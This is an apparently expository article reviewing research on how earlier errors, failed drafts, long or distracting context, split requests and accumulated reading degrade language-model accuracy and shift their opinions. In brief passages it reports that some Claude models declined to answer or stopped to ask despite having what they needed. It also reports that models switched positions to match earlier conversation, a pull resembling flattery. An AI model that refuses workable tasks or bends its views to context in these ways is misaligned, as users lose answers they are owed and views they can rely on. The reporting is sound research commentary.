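They found both effects. The smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1 even after 99 correct replies, which they would not be if they were only inferring from past errors that the writer was careless. Accuracy at turn 100 also fell as the number of wrong totals in the history rose. This second effect is self-conditioning, and because the experiment controlled how many errors the history contained, it shows that the errors caused the drop. Larger size helped only with the first effect.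 Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were still nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was fully correct, but they too got worse as the share of errors rose.

Each turn brings a new word and needs a new total, so the model can't copy an earlier wrong answer, only the pattern of answering incorrectly. That fits the careless-writer account from the previous section fairly well. Another possible explanation is that a history full of wrong totals is evidence that the task doesn't call for exact sums.

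A side observation by Sinha and colleagues shows plain pattern-following more clearly. They asked Gemma 3 models to think step by step before answering. When earlier turns in the history showed only answers, the models stopped writing out their working, even though the instruction to do so was still in the context. Keeping the working in the history kept the models writing out their steps, but they still showed self-conditioning, getting worse as the history filled with errors.

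By contrast, Qwen3 models with thinking enabled were about as accurate at turn 100 whatever the error rate, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models more to get the answer right than to continue the text. Another possible reason they give is that the harness deletes the thinking from earlier turns, so the model has to think through each turn anew. They also found that the models' thinking didn't refer to previous answers at all. Presumably the models recalculated the total each time, which the task allows because every word and value is still in the context. A coding agent can rarely ignore its earlier mistakes in this way, since they may be in the files it has to work on.

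Sinha and colleagues also looked for the effect in more realistic tasks. They reviewed a published collection of failed agent runs by hand and judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA (questions that need web research and tools), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text world) resembled self-conditioning. They had no comparison runs with an error-free history, so the results show that the pattern is common among failed runs, but not that earlier errors caused later ones.

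### Showing a model a failed solution

In the running-total task, the errors are in answers to earlier questions. Users more often encounter a failed attempt at the question they still want answered. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this case with 11 reasoning models on eight tasks covering contest mathematics, exam questions, code and a number puzzle. They first ran the open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) with no earlier attempts in the prompt, and collected wrong solutions from the three strongest on each task. They then put one or two of these drafts in a prompt, with instructions to check each draft step by step, stop at the first fatal error, give a verdict, and write a correct solution, reusing any sound ideas.

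These are the scores on ten problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students, averaged over 16 attempts at each problem:

| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8% | 98.8% | 95.0% |
| GPT-5 | 88.8% | 88.1% | 86.3% |
| Nemotron-32B | 83.8% | 67.5% | 63.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.3% | 43.8% | 43.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 41.3% | 30.0% |
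| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 17.5% | 21.3% |

A single bad draft cut GPT-OSS-20B's score by two thirds but barely affected GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. On the other three mathematics sets, the largest loss with one draft was about 6 percentage points for GPT-5 and about 4 for Gemini 3 Pro. Because of the cost, Cheng and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro only on mathematics, so the study doesn't show how they would do on the other tasks, where some of the open-weight models did worst. On MMLU-Redux, a set of four-option exam questions, Qwen3-32B fell from 70.6% to 22.0% with two wrong drafts. Guessing would score 25%, so the drafts must have pulled the model towards particular wrong options as well as making its answers more random.

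Cheng and colleagues called this pull towards attempts with a similar structure and similar errors "contextual drag". They measured structural similarity in the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. Any answer can be drawn as a tree, with the numbers as leaves and the operations as branching points. The distance between two answers is the smallest number of changes needed to turn one tree into the other, where each change adds, removes or relabels a leaf or branching point.

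Suppose the task is to make 24 from the numbers 2, 3, 4 and 6, and the failed draft is 6 × 4 + 3 − 2, which makes 25. The correct answer 6 × 4 × (3 − 2) keeps the draft's product and is three changes away from it, while 3 × (6 + 4 − 2), also correct, drops the product and is four changes away. Across the models, answers were on average clearly closer to the draft when the model had seen it than when it had not, which indicates that drafts influence the structure of later answers. Removing the invitation to reuse sound ideas from the draft made little difference.

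Cheng and colleagues take this to mean that models follow the draft's reasoning without copying it outright. They may be right, but an average distance can't distinguish many loose imitations from fewer exact repeats, which have a distance of zero. The example also shows that staying close to the draft isn't always bad.

#### Warning the model that the draft is wrong

To test whether the models had simply mistaken the drafts' answers for correct ones, Cheng and colleagues added a warning to the prompt, repeated several times in capitals, that the draft's final answer was incorrect and that the model must not copy it. On the AIME 2024 problems, GPT-OSS-20B scored 17.5% with or without the warning, while GPT-OSS-120B fell from 43.8% to 25.0% with it. Nemotron-32B rose from 67.5% to 76.9%, slightly more than half of the way back to its clean-slate score, and both Qwen3 models recovered some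 of their losses.

The failure looks odder on the exam questions, because ruling out one option of four is a real hint. On MMLU-Redux, five of the six models given the warning beat their own clean-slate scores. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, also has four options, but none of the six models beat its clean-slate score there, even though the warning gave them strictly more information.

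Part of the explanation is probably that the warning doesn't locate the error. The model still has to check the draft, and if it can't find the bad step, it may well keep that step along with the good ones. This would explain why a warning helps some models more than others. But it can't easily explain a third comparison, in which Cheng and colleagues kept only the runs where the model's own output had labeled the draft incorrect. On AIME 2024, GPT-OSS-20B still scored only 28.5% in those runs, against 51.9% when it started without a draft. Nemotron-7B scored 76.0%, against 67.5%.

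These two results deserve different amounts of trust. Keeping only the runs with a correct verdict tends to keep the runs that were going well, which flatters every model. So the gain for Nemotron-7B may be partly or wholly an effect of the filter, whereas GPT-OSS-20B did badly in spite of it. (A correct verdict doesn't guarantee that the model had found the real mistake, though. It could have rejected the draft for a bad reason.)

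In the running-total task, the errors were in the assistant's own turns, where they could be evidence about the writer of the next turn. In the warning experiment, they were in a draft that the user's message presented for inspection, and all the drafts for AIME 2024 came from models other than GPT-OSS-20B. If a model infers the quality of the writer, someone else's rejected work gives it little reason to predict that its own will be poor. The drag occurred anyway, so copying, or something close to it, better explains this kind of error.

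#### Feeding answers back

Many systems prompt a model to improve its own answer over several rounds. When Cheng and colleagues did this with GPT-OSS-20B, its accuracy fell from round to round, while the accuracy of a majority vote over independent attempts rose steadily.

The scores for single drafts may explain this. GPT-OSS-20B scored 51.9% on the AIME 2024 problems with no draft in the prompt, 73.1% with a correct draft, and 17.5% with a wrong one. Showing it a draft therefore raises its score only if the draft is right more than about 62% of the time, and its own first attempts are right less often than that. If its own drafts affect it as the planted ones did, a second round should score about 46%, and repeated rounds should settle near 39%. This calculation is rough, but it shows how a model can lose right answers by revising its own drafts, even though right answers in the context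 help it a great deal.

### Repeating the same answer

Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, studied a situation closer to an ordinary chat. In some conversations, the user asks a question, a planted assistant reply gives a wrong answer, and the user repeats the question without comment. In others, there is no earlier reply, but the user adds a suggestion of the form "I think the correct answer is ...". The model then settles on a narrower set of outputs than it would have produced by itself, which the researchers call pigeonholing.

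They gave three commercial models 43 problems about the geometry of shapes:

| Model | No error in context | After two wrong assistant replies | After a wrong suggestion from the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6% | 16.6% | 17.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.9% | 38.1% | 41.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.6% | 79.3% | 68.6% |

Nam and colleagues report average relative falls of 37% and 39%, which correspond to about 20 and 22 percentage points. The falls varied widely between models. After wrong assistant replies, GPT-4.1 lost 29 points and Sonnet 4.6 lost 5.

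One experiment tested the effect of repetition by planting one to five wrong replies in the history of three small open-weight models, which then answered six sets of multiple-choice questions. Averaged over the sets, Gemma-2-2B's accuracy fell from 41% to 24% after one wrong reply and to 16% after five. Qwen2.5-3B fell from 58% to 48% and then 38%. Qwen3-4B, the strongest of the three, fell from 65% to 59% and then 49%. The first wrong reply accounted for a large share of the drop, roughly as in the careless-writer calculation, though the share varied by model.

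The models adopted the planted answers, even though these were picked at random from the wrong options and so weren't mistakes the models were already inclined to make. Each four-option question has three wrong options, so about a third of a model's errors would match the planted answer by chance. For Gemma-2-2B on GPQA, 45% of errors matched it after two wrong replies and 94% after five. Seven small models all showed the same rise, and after ten wrong replies at least 75% of each model's errors matched the planted answer.

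When the question was repeated, the models mostly became more likely to repeat the old answer, which is hard to reconcile with a sensible reading of the conversation. Someone who asks a question again without comment is probably unhappy with the first answer, and a contractor reading the log would try something else. Nothing in the context suggests that five identical replies are independent evidence for the same answer, though a defender of the evidence account could count them that way. A model able to solve the problem also has much better evidence in the problem itself.

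#### Correct examples also narrow the output

Planted answers affect how much a model's answers vary, as well as how accurate they are. Nam and colleagues measured this variation over 50 attempts and found that it shrank by similar amounts whether the planted answers were right or wrong. For Gemma-2-9B, the entropy of the answers (0 if every attempt agrees, 2 bits if all four options are equally common) fell from 0.86 bits to 0 after ten wrong replies and to 0.01 after ten right ones.

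They also took five programming problems and wrote a sample solution to each using an unusual approach, such as looking the answer up in a complete table instead of computing it. Sonnet 4.6 had never used any of the five approaches before. After five planted replies containing the sample, it used the sample's approach in all 50 attempts on three of the problems, and the 50 attempts for each problem were identical character for character. GPT-4.1 used the approach the user suggested every time on three problems and never on the other two.

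A model can adopt the structure of an example while fixing a mistake in it, which is roughly what Cheng and colleagues asked their models to do. Sonnet 4.6 did this on the fifth problem. The sample, as printed in the paper, defines a function called "recursion" but then calls one named "solve". After seeing it, Sonnet 4.6 wrote a version that kept the design, and even the wording of some comments, but corrected the calls.

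Open-ended questions gave the most extreme narrowing. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was asked the same question 50 times with no earlier replies in the context, it gave 49 different replies on average to questions from PRISM, a collection of real users' queries. With five copies of one earlier reply in the context, it gave 8. GPT-4.1 went only from 48 to 46. These counts treat replies as different if a single character differs, but a measure based on meaning also showed a clear narrowing for Gemini. The narrowing may not be a fault, since there is some reason to repeat an answer already given five times. It matters mainly to users who want something new.

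#### Changing sides

Nam and colleagues also asked models for yes or no answers on 56 controversial claims, such as that employers should be allowed to track their staff. With no earlier conversation, the models switched from their usual side less than 5% of the time. They switched in 28% of answers on average after two planted replies taking the opposite side, and in 18% after the user declared a strong belief in the opposite side. Sonnet 4.6 switched most often, in 40% of answers after the planted replies and 25% after the user's statement.

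The model's supposed past answers moved it more than the user did. This is a little surprising, because assistant messages have no authority under the instruction hierarchy and people usually worry that chatbots flatter the user. The comparison isn't quite even, since the assistant took the opposite side twice and the user only once, and for GPT-4.1 the two effects were nearly the same size. Still, the result suggests that some apparent flattery is a pull towards whatever position is already in the conversation.

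### Whether reasoning removes the effect

Sinha and colleagues report that thinking fixes self-conditioning, but Cheng and colleagues report that contextual drag badly affects reasoning models. Both used Qwen3 models with thinking enabled, so the disagreement must come from the tasks or the prompts, not from which models count as reasoning models.

The deletion of earlier reasoning is one candidate, since a model can't get stuck in thinking it never sees, but deletion doesn't seem to be enough to protect a model. Cheng and colleagues also stripped the thinking from their drafts, and the drag persisted. Their drafts still contained a written solution with its steps, whereas the running-total history held only numbers, and that difference might matter. However, Nam and colleagues inserted wrong answers with no working, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was allowed some thinking, still lost 27 points.

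The instruction to examine the draft may explain the difference. The running-total prompts didn't ask the models to look at their old answers, and the models didn't look at them. Cheng and colleagues told their models to go through the draft step by step, but also ran a version without that instruction. With one wrong draft on AIME 2024, GPT-OSS-20B scored 41.3% without the instruction and 17.5% with it. So about 24 points of the 34-point drop depend on telling the model to check the draft carefully. Most people would expect that instruction to help, and it isn't clear why it hurt.

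On the same problems, though, the instruction made little difference for Qwen3. Qwen3-32B scored 43.8% without it and 41.3% with it, both more than 20 points below its clean-slate score of 65.0%. On GPQA the instruction helped, and removing it lowered Qwen3-32B's score by another 12 points. The prompt without the instruction still mentions the draft and allows the model to adopt it if correct, so this doesn't test whether the model can ignore the draft altogether. But the instruction to check can't explain why the same family of models was immune in one study and not in the other.

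The remaining difference is between a new step and a retry. In the running-total task, an old total is never a candidate for the current answer, and the model can work out the sum afresh. In a retry, the failed draft is already an answer to the same question, and it's plausible enough that a strong model produced it. The results of Nam and colleagues fit this, because their questions were also retries.

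Difficulty probably matters too. A model that can think first adds up words easily and doesn't need help from the history. On a contest problem that it solves half the time, a hint can be useful, so a bad draft can mislead it. Qwen3-4B (in a version that doesn't think first) shows a similar contrast. Five wrong replies lowered its accuracy only from 97% to 95% on ARC, a set of school science questions, but from 41% to 15% on GPQA. Nam and colleagues doubt, however, that competence protects a model, because in many cases a model's success on a question before the planted errors was only weakly related to its success afterward. The relation was weak for GPT-4.1 (a correlation of 0.13 after wrong assistant replies), but stronger for Sonnet 4.6 (0.52) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.73). These last two models mostly kept the answers they had been sure of.

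The number of tokens a model can use for thinking may also affect how much a wrong draft lowers its score. With one wrong draft, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 5 points on AIME 2024 in the tests by Cheng and colleagues, far less than the 27 it lost on the geometry problems, where Nam and colleagues had capped its thinking at 2,048 tokens. That cap is short for a hard problem. The problems and prompts also differed, so this explanation is only a guess.

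A simple experiment could settle the matter. It would give a reasoning model a running-total history with errors in it, then ask for the next total in half the trials and for an old total that the history gets wrong in the other half. If retries are the problem, accuracy should drop only when the model is asked for an old total. Until someone runs this experiment, it seems safest to read "thinking fixes self-conditioning" as a claim about new steps. The claim may not cover the agent about to make its third attempt at the duplicate invoices, which has two plausible but failed answers in its context.

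### Hard problems and the size of the effect

Cheng and colleagues kept only problems on which the three strongest open-weight models together gave at least two right and two wrong answers. This left 10 of 30 problems from AIME 2024 and 569 of 2,629 from MMLU-Redux. Wrong drafts can lower accuracy most on such problems, so the losses are larger than they would be on a whole test. GPT-OSS-20B lost 36 points on the selected MMLU-Redux questions, which would be about 8 points over the full set if the other questions were unaffected.

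The coding tests by Nam and colleagues were more selective still. For each model, they took 50 problems that it had failed at the first try and added incorrect solutions to the history. Success fell by 36% on average after five wrong assistant replies and by 45% after a wrong suggestion from the user. These are relative falls from what was probably a low starting point. If a model solves 20% of such problems without a planted solution, a 36% fall takes it to about 13%, a drop of only 7 percentage points. Nam and colleagues also point out that comparing the models with each other is misleading, because each was tested on its own set of failures.

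The selected problems are the right ones for deciding whether to continue a bad session or start again, because failed attempts mostly enter a context on problems that are hard for the model. The same results would be a poor guide to how much accuracy a typical user loses over a week.

For the strongest models, the choice of problems may instead understate the harm from wrong drafts. Cheng and colleagues chose problems that were hard for open-weight models, but Gemini 3 Pro solved nearly all of some sets. A model can readily discard a wrong draft on a problem it finds easy, so its small losses may reflect the problems more than its resistance to errors. One result does look like real resistance, though it covers only 16 problems. On the 2024 problems from HMMT, a harder contest, GPT-5 had a baseline of 76.6%, which left plenty of room to fall, and scored 77.7% after a wrong draft. A better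 test would give each model problems that it solves about half the time.

The newest models in these experiments are Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and other models had surpassed both by the end of 2026. The stronger models tested mostly lost less accuracy to planted errors, so the models that have since surpassed them might also lose less. Sonnet 4.6 is a reason for caution, though, because it lost the least accuracy of the three commercial models on the geometry problems but most often changed its opinion to match the context.

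## Experiments on length, irrelevant text and earlier conversation

Smaller models in the running-total experiment were less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1, even when every earlier answer in the history was correct. That history contained no mistakes to copy, so the simplest suspect is its length. Developers call a decline in performance as the context grows "context rot". (Some use the same term for project files that no longer match the code, which is a separate problem.)

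Length is hard to test by itself because any text that lengthens a context also adds content. For example, a hundred turns of running totals contain a hundred numbers that resemble the next answer. Researchers therefore keep the question fixed and change what surrounds it, using blank space, random words, essays, or sentences that nearly answer the question.

### Finding one sentence in a long text

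Nelson Liu and colleagues (2023) showed that models use information in the middle of a long context less well than information near the beginning or end. Shi and colleagues (2023) showed that a single irrelevant sentence can disrupt a model's reasoning on a short problem.

Many later tests hide a sentence (the needle) in a long document (the haystack) and ask a question that the needle answers. Leading models got nearly perfect scores on the easy version, which takes little more than matching the words of the question. For *Context Rot* (2025), Chroma ran harder versions on 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It kept each needle and question the same while making the haystack longer. Performance fell with length, and fell faster when the needle was less similar in meaning to the question. The better models could answer even the loosely matched questions in short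 texts, so those questions weren't too hard in themselves. The needle's position made no notable difference, unlike in the 2023 work.

Chroma then shuffled the sentences of the haystack, and all 18 models did better. This is evidence against the idea that the number of tokens hurts performance, since both versions contain the same sentences. Most people would guess the opposite result, because an out-of-place sentence should stand out more in an orderly essay. Nobody seems to have a good explanation yet.

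The closest of these tests to ordinary use gave models a chat history of about 113,000 tokens and a question about it, or just the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model scored higher on the short version. But the long version adds length, misleading passages and a search all at once, so it can't show which of them does the harm. The Claude models had the largest gap, mainly because they often declined to answer. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, replied that the history didn't give the dates it needed, when it did. (Chroma works on retrieval, so it has a commercial interest in showing that short, well-chosen contexts work better.)

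In another test, the models had to copy a long run of one repeated word with a single odd word in it, such as "apples" in a run of "apple". Accuracy fell for every model as the run grew towards 10,000 words. The model's own output also fills the window in this test, and the repetition strongly favours the common word over the odd one, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of length either. Claude Opus 4 sometimes stopped and responded with a question about whether to correct the odd word, although the instruction was to copy the text exactly. The question makes sense if the model treated the odd word as evidence of a typing error.

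Scores for newer models vary widely on a test that asks for one of eight similar items in a long conversation. For March 2026, *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) reports 76% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 24.5% for Gemini 3 Pro at a million tokens, and 36.6% for GPT-5.4 between 512,000 and a million. All three models accept a million tokens, so the size of a window is a poor guide to how well a model uses it. The test also requires the model to tell the right item from seven similar ones, so length may not be the reason for a low score.

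### Padding a prompt with blank or neutral text

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, put filler between the facts and the question in short problems. In one example, the facts are that x1 = 100 and x2 = x1, and the question is what x3 equals if x3 = x2 + 46. Without filler, the model answers 146. With 25,000 spaces as filler, it restates every fact correctly, including that x2 equals 100, and then writes that it doesn't have the value of x2.

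The same thing happened on a larger scale. With about 30,000 tokens of essays as filler, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 exam problems word for word, yet its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%. Filler made of spaces did less harm than essays, but 30,000 tokens of it still lowered the scores of Llama and Mistral, the two open-weight models tested, by at least 7 points on every task and by up to 48. Moving the facts to the end, next to the question, reduced the losses without removing them. When Mistral recited the relevant facts and then solved the problem from a new, short prompt, its score on school mathematics with about 26,000 tokens of essays rose from 35.5% to 66.7%, which shows that it could find the facts in the long prompt but often failed to use them there.

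Commercial models mostly lost less accuracy. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on the mathematics problems and 1.0 on the exam questions, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on the mathematics problems and lost 3.9 on the exam questions. A Claude model fell from 82.2% to 14.6% on the exam questions. That is worse than guessing, so the spaces probably disrupted something other than its reasoning, perhaps the format of its answers.

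Du and colleagues then masked the filler, hiding it from attention, the mechanism a model uses to weigh earlier tokens. Llama and Mistral could use only the facts and the question, which kept their positions 30,000 tokens apart. The models' scores still fell by between 7.9 and 50 points, depending on the task. Du and colleagues conclude that length alone hurts performance.

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, repeated the masking on a simpler task and added a control. The model had to recall a made-up fact, such as "the secret code of the river is 4821", from a context filled with random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model, got at least 96% right with up to 32,000 tokens of this filler. When Liu masked the same filler, accuracy fell by 46 percentage points. Since accuracy was high with the filler visible, the masking must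 have caused the drop. Liu's explanation is that training never includes long runs of missing positions.

Blank space may not be neutral either. On exam questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1% without filler, 57.5% with 4,096 tokens of neutral text, and 36.0% with the same amount of blank space. Thousands of spaces in a row are rare in real documents, and where they occur, they may well separate unrelated things. A model that had learned this could treat a huge gap as evidence that the facts above it belong to another problem. This is speculation, but it would fit the odd answer about x2.

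The evidence that neutral text barely lowers accuracy at looking up a fact is fairly good, at least in small models (Liu's had at most 3 billion parameters in this task). The effect on reasoning is less clear. Liu didn't test visible neutral text on exam questions beyond 4,096 tokens, so we don't know how much of the drop in accuracy that Du and colleagues found at 30,000 tokens came from length and how much from strange input.

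### Text that resembles the answer

Chroma also tested distractors, which are sentences on the same topic as the needle that don't quite answer the question. The question asked for the best writing advice from a college classmate, and the needle gave that advice as writing every week. One distractor gave the best tip from a college professor, and another gave advice from the classmate that the writer no longer believed. A single distractor lowered performance, four lowered it further, and the drop was larger in longer texts. GPT models often answered confidently from a distractor, while Claude models were more likely to reply that they couldn't find an answer. Gao and colleagues (2026), whom Liu cites, kept the length fixed and found that accuracy had already fallen sharply once hard distractors filled a tenth of the context.

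Attention offers a simple reason why a little similar text could do more harm than a lot of unrelated text. Each token in the context gets a score for how relevant it is. If the evidence scores $s_0$ and the other $n$ tokens score $s_1$ to $s_n$, the evidence receives this share of the attention:

$$\frac{e^{s_0}}{e^{s_0} + e^{s_1} + \dots + e^{s_n}}$$

If each filler token has an attention score 15 below that of the evidence, 32,000 filler tokens together take only about 1% of the attention. One near-copy that scores the same as the evidence takes half.

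Liu tested this by filling the context with sentences in the same form as the fact, each giving a secret code for one of 51 things. Accuracy for Qwen2.5-1.5B fell to between 11% and 21% at lengths from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Nearly all the harm came from sentences that gave a different code for the river. In contexts of up to 2,048 tokens, the five models got 97 to 100% right when there were no such sentences and 25 to 52% right when there was at least one. Across 126,473 trials, the attention left on the evidence explained 35 to 58% of the variation in loss, depending on the model, while length explained 2 to 8%. Liu didn't change the attention directly, so this association, though close, may not be causal.

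If one sentence gives the river's code as 4821 and another gives it as 7350, however, nothing in the context shows which is right, and even a perfect reader could only guess. Liu measures loss as the natural logarithm of how many times less likely the correct code becomes. A fair guess between two codes therefore gives a loss of ln 2, or 0.69, and a guess among three gives 1.10. Qwen2.5-1.5B's loss was 1.37 with one rival code and 2.24 with two, about twice the loss from guessing in each case. So roughly half the loss was unavoidable, and the experiment partly measures what happens when a question has no single answer.

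Real sessions usually contain a clue to which version is current. After two failed fixes, the agent working on the duplicate invoices has three versions of the resend function in its context, and the last is the one now in the file. The secret codes had no dates or order, so Liu's results don't measure how well a model uses such clues.

### A request split across several turns

Earlier text can also harm a model's answers in a short conversation. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split each of 600 requests from existing tests into pieces. In one request, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that he can make 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. As a control, the researchers also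 gave the model being tested the same pieces as a bulleted list in a single message.

These are the scores for GPT-4.1, one of the 15 models tested:

| Task | Original request | Pieces in one message | Pieces across turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Calls to other programs | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Captions for tables | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
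| School mathematics | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summaries | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Averaged over all models and tasks, the bulleted version kept about 95% of the original score, so the rewording had little effect on scores. Splitting the request across turns lowered scores by 39% in relative terms, so a score of 90 would drop to about 55. Strong and weak models lost about the same share of their scores, and the two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest.

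Length can't explain much of this loss. In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting a request into two pieces was enough to cause the problem, and splitting it into eight made little further difference. Splitting a translation task caused no loss. Each message in that task added two sentences to translate, and later messages didn't change how the model should have handled earlier ones. In the other tasks, a new piece could make the whole previous answer wrong.

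#### Ability and consistency

Each model attempted each request ten times, which let Laban and colleagues divide the fall into two parts. If $S$ is the set of scores for one request, they define aptitude $A$ and unreliability $U$ as

$$A = \text{percentile}_{90}(S), \qquad U = \text{percentile}_{90}(S) - \text{percentile}_{10}(S)$$

Aptitude is roughly how well the model does on a good run, and unreliability is the gap between good and bad runs. An average can drop from 90% to 60% because the model now always fails three in ten requests it used to solve, or because it solves the same requests as before but only two times in three. The results looked more like the second case, since aptitude fell by 16% on average while unreliability rose by 112%.

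The measure exaggerates the contrast a little. Four of the six tasks score each attempt as right or wrong. With ten attempts and the usual way of computing percentiles, a request that the model solves anywhere from two to eight times gets the maximum score for both aptitude and unreliability. A drop from eight successes to two would therefore change neither score. Still, the result is encouraging in one way, since most of the lost requests were ones the model could still solve on some runs.

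Setting the temperature to its lowest value didn't help much. GPT-4o's unreliability was still about 30 points when the request came in pieces, compared with 2.8 when it received the whole request. Even then, the output is never perfectly repeatable in practice, and a one-token difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

#### Answering too early

Models often offered a complete solution before they had all the requirements. In the code and mathematics tasks, conversations in which the first full answer came in the first fifth of the turns scored 30.9 on average, against 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. All 15 models scored higher when they answered late. However, the experiment did not control when models answered, and some problems may both invite a quick answer and be harder to get right, which could explain part of the difference.

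A variant in which the user's last message repeated every piece is a better test. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59.1% when the request was split across messages, 76.6% when the last message also repeated all the pieces, and 90.9% when the same pieces arrived in one message with no earlier conversation. The repetition put all the information in one place, so the remaining 14-point gap must come from the earlier exchange, including the model's own answers. This fits the experiments with planted wrong answers, except that here the models produced the bad drafts themselves.

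The drafts also affected correct answers. Correct programs from split conversations were 27% longer on average than those written from the whole request. The models seem to have added to their first guess rather than discarding it, though Laban and colleagues didn't check what the extra code was for.

#### Simulated and real users

The simulated user never changed its mind, always supplied everything the model needed, and didn't give up in frustration, so Laban and colleagues expect real conversations to go worse. The scoring also favored split conversations. As Laban and colleagues explain in the 2026 version of the paper, a split conversation got credit for its best answer at any turn, while a whole request allowed only one try. But in other ways the simulation was harder than a real conversation. A real user can warn the model that more details are coming, or say what is wrong with an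 answer, and few people reveal their requirements one at a time. It isn't clear whether real conversations would go better or worse overall than the simulated ones.

In February 2026, The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reported that Laban's team had repeated the tests on newer models. The fall had shrunk from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python tasks. The improvement may be smaller than these figures suggest because their baselines differ. According to The Decoder, the 33% figure is relative to the pieces in one message, while the 39% is relative to the original request. Relative to the pieces in one message, the 2025 fall was about 36%.

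### Opinions after debate and reading

In those tests the earlier text led models away from a correct answer. A moral or political question may have no correct answer, but users might still expect an assistant's view to stay the same from one day to the next. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for an opinion, gave them a task that filled the context, and then asked again. They also tested actions by having models choose among tools, where each choice implied a view. A model might, for example, support veganism when asked and then book a steakhouse. Another model, GPT-5-mini, judged which side each action favoured.

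In the debates, two models argued with each other about moral dilemmas and about whether to comply with risky requests. In the reading task, a model read political writing of up to 80,000 words and then answered survey questions on topics such as gun control. In the research task, it searched for material itself and wrote a report. The table gives the percentage of opinions and actions that changed:

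| Model | Debate: opinions | Debate: actions | Reading: opinions | Reading: actions | Research: opinions | Research: actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 | 1.7 | 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 40.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 | 10.6 | 14.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 9.1 | 10.1 | 8.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 6.7 | 15.6 | 5.3 | 10.8 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 | 23.3 | 10.8 | 24.7 |
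| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 | 25.6 | 9.5 | 23.6 |

GPT-5 changed 72.7% of its opinions when another model used facts to persuade it. Under this sort of one-sided persuasion, the opinions of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 changed mostly in the first few rounds, while their actions kept changing up to round ten.

The debates used different questions from the reading, and the risky requests were ones on which the two models disagreed to begin with, so the table doesn't establish that debate moves models more than books do. A model given a good argument arguably should change its answer, and the percentages include changes made for good and bad reasons alike.

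Some of the changes are probably noise. The main results include no comparison in which a model answers the same question twice with nothing in between. Nam and colleagues found that models with no earlier conversation switched sides less than 5% of the time, though they used different questions and mostly different models. By that rough standard, GPT-5's opinions didn't move after research but clearly did after debate.

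After reading, the models' opinions moved overall towards the politics of the text. GPT-5 initially gave conservative answers to 21.6% of the questions. Conservative texts raised that share by 7.2 points and progressive texts lowered it by 1.4, an average shift of 4.3 points towards the text's side. Since 13.5% of its answers changed in total, about a third of those changes must have been away from the side the text favoured. The same calculation gives a little over a third for Claude Sonnet 4. The percentages in the table therefore considerably overstate how far reading pulls a model's opinions towards the text.

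Geng and colleagues tested whether particular passages caused the change by blanking out the sentences most closely related to each survey question and, separately, showing the model only those sentences. On a selection of conservative texts and questions where Grok 4 had changed 90.0% of its opinions, it still changed 90.0% with the 200 most related sentences blanked out. They conclude that the broader framing of a text matters more than specific information about the topic. But Grok 4 also changed 90.0% when shown only the 50 most related sentences, which suggests that either part of the text was enough. They chose the sentences with a computer measure of similarity, which could easily miss a passage about individual liberty that bears directly on gun control but never mentions guns.

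## Experiments with outdated instruction files and outdated memories

Some of the most troublesome text in a context window was once correct, like the line about tests/unit in the billing project's AGENTS.md. Such lines help researchers distinguish evidence from commands, because newer and better evidence should outweigh an outdated fact but not an outdated command.

### How often instruction files go stale

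Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, checked 356 public repositories for one kind of staleness, in which an instruction file names a function, script or folder that no longer exists. They used an existing program for checking README files, which collects everything in the file that looks like a name from the code. The program counts a name as stale if it appears in the code from the day the file was added but not in the current code. It flagged 230 of 18,048 names, in 82 of the 356 repositories (23.0%).

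Treude and Baltes acknowledge that this figure is only a rough guide. When one of them checked 50 flagged names by hand, 32 were stale, 12 were false alarms and 6 were unclear. At least half of the flagged repositories had only one flagged name, so if the false alarms were spread evenly, the share of repositories with a genuine case would be nearer 15 to 18%. On the other hand, the program ignores names that someone added to the file later, and it can't detect an outdated convention, because an instruction to use print() doesn't name anything that has disappeared.

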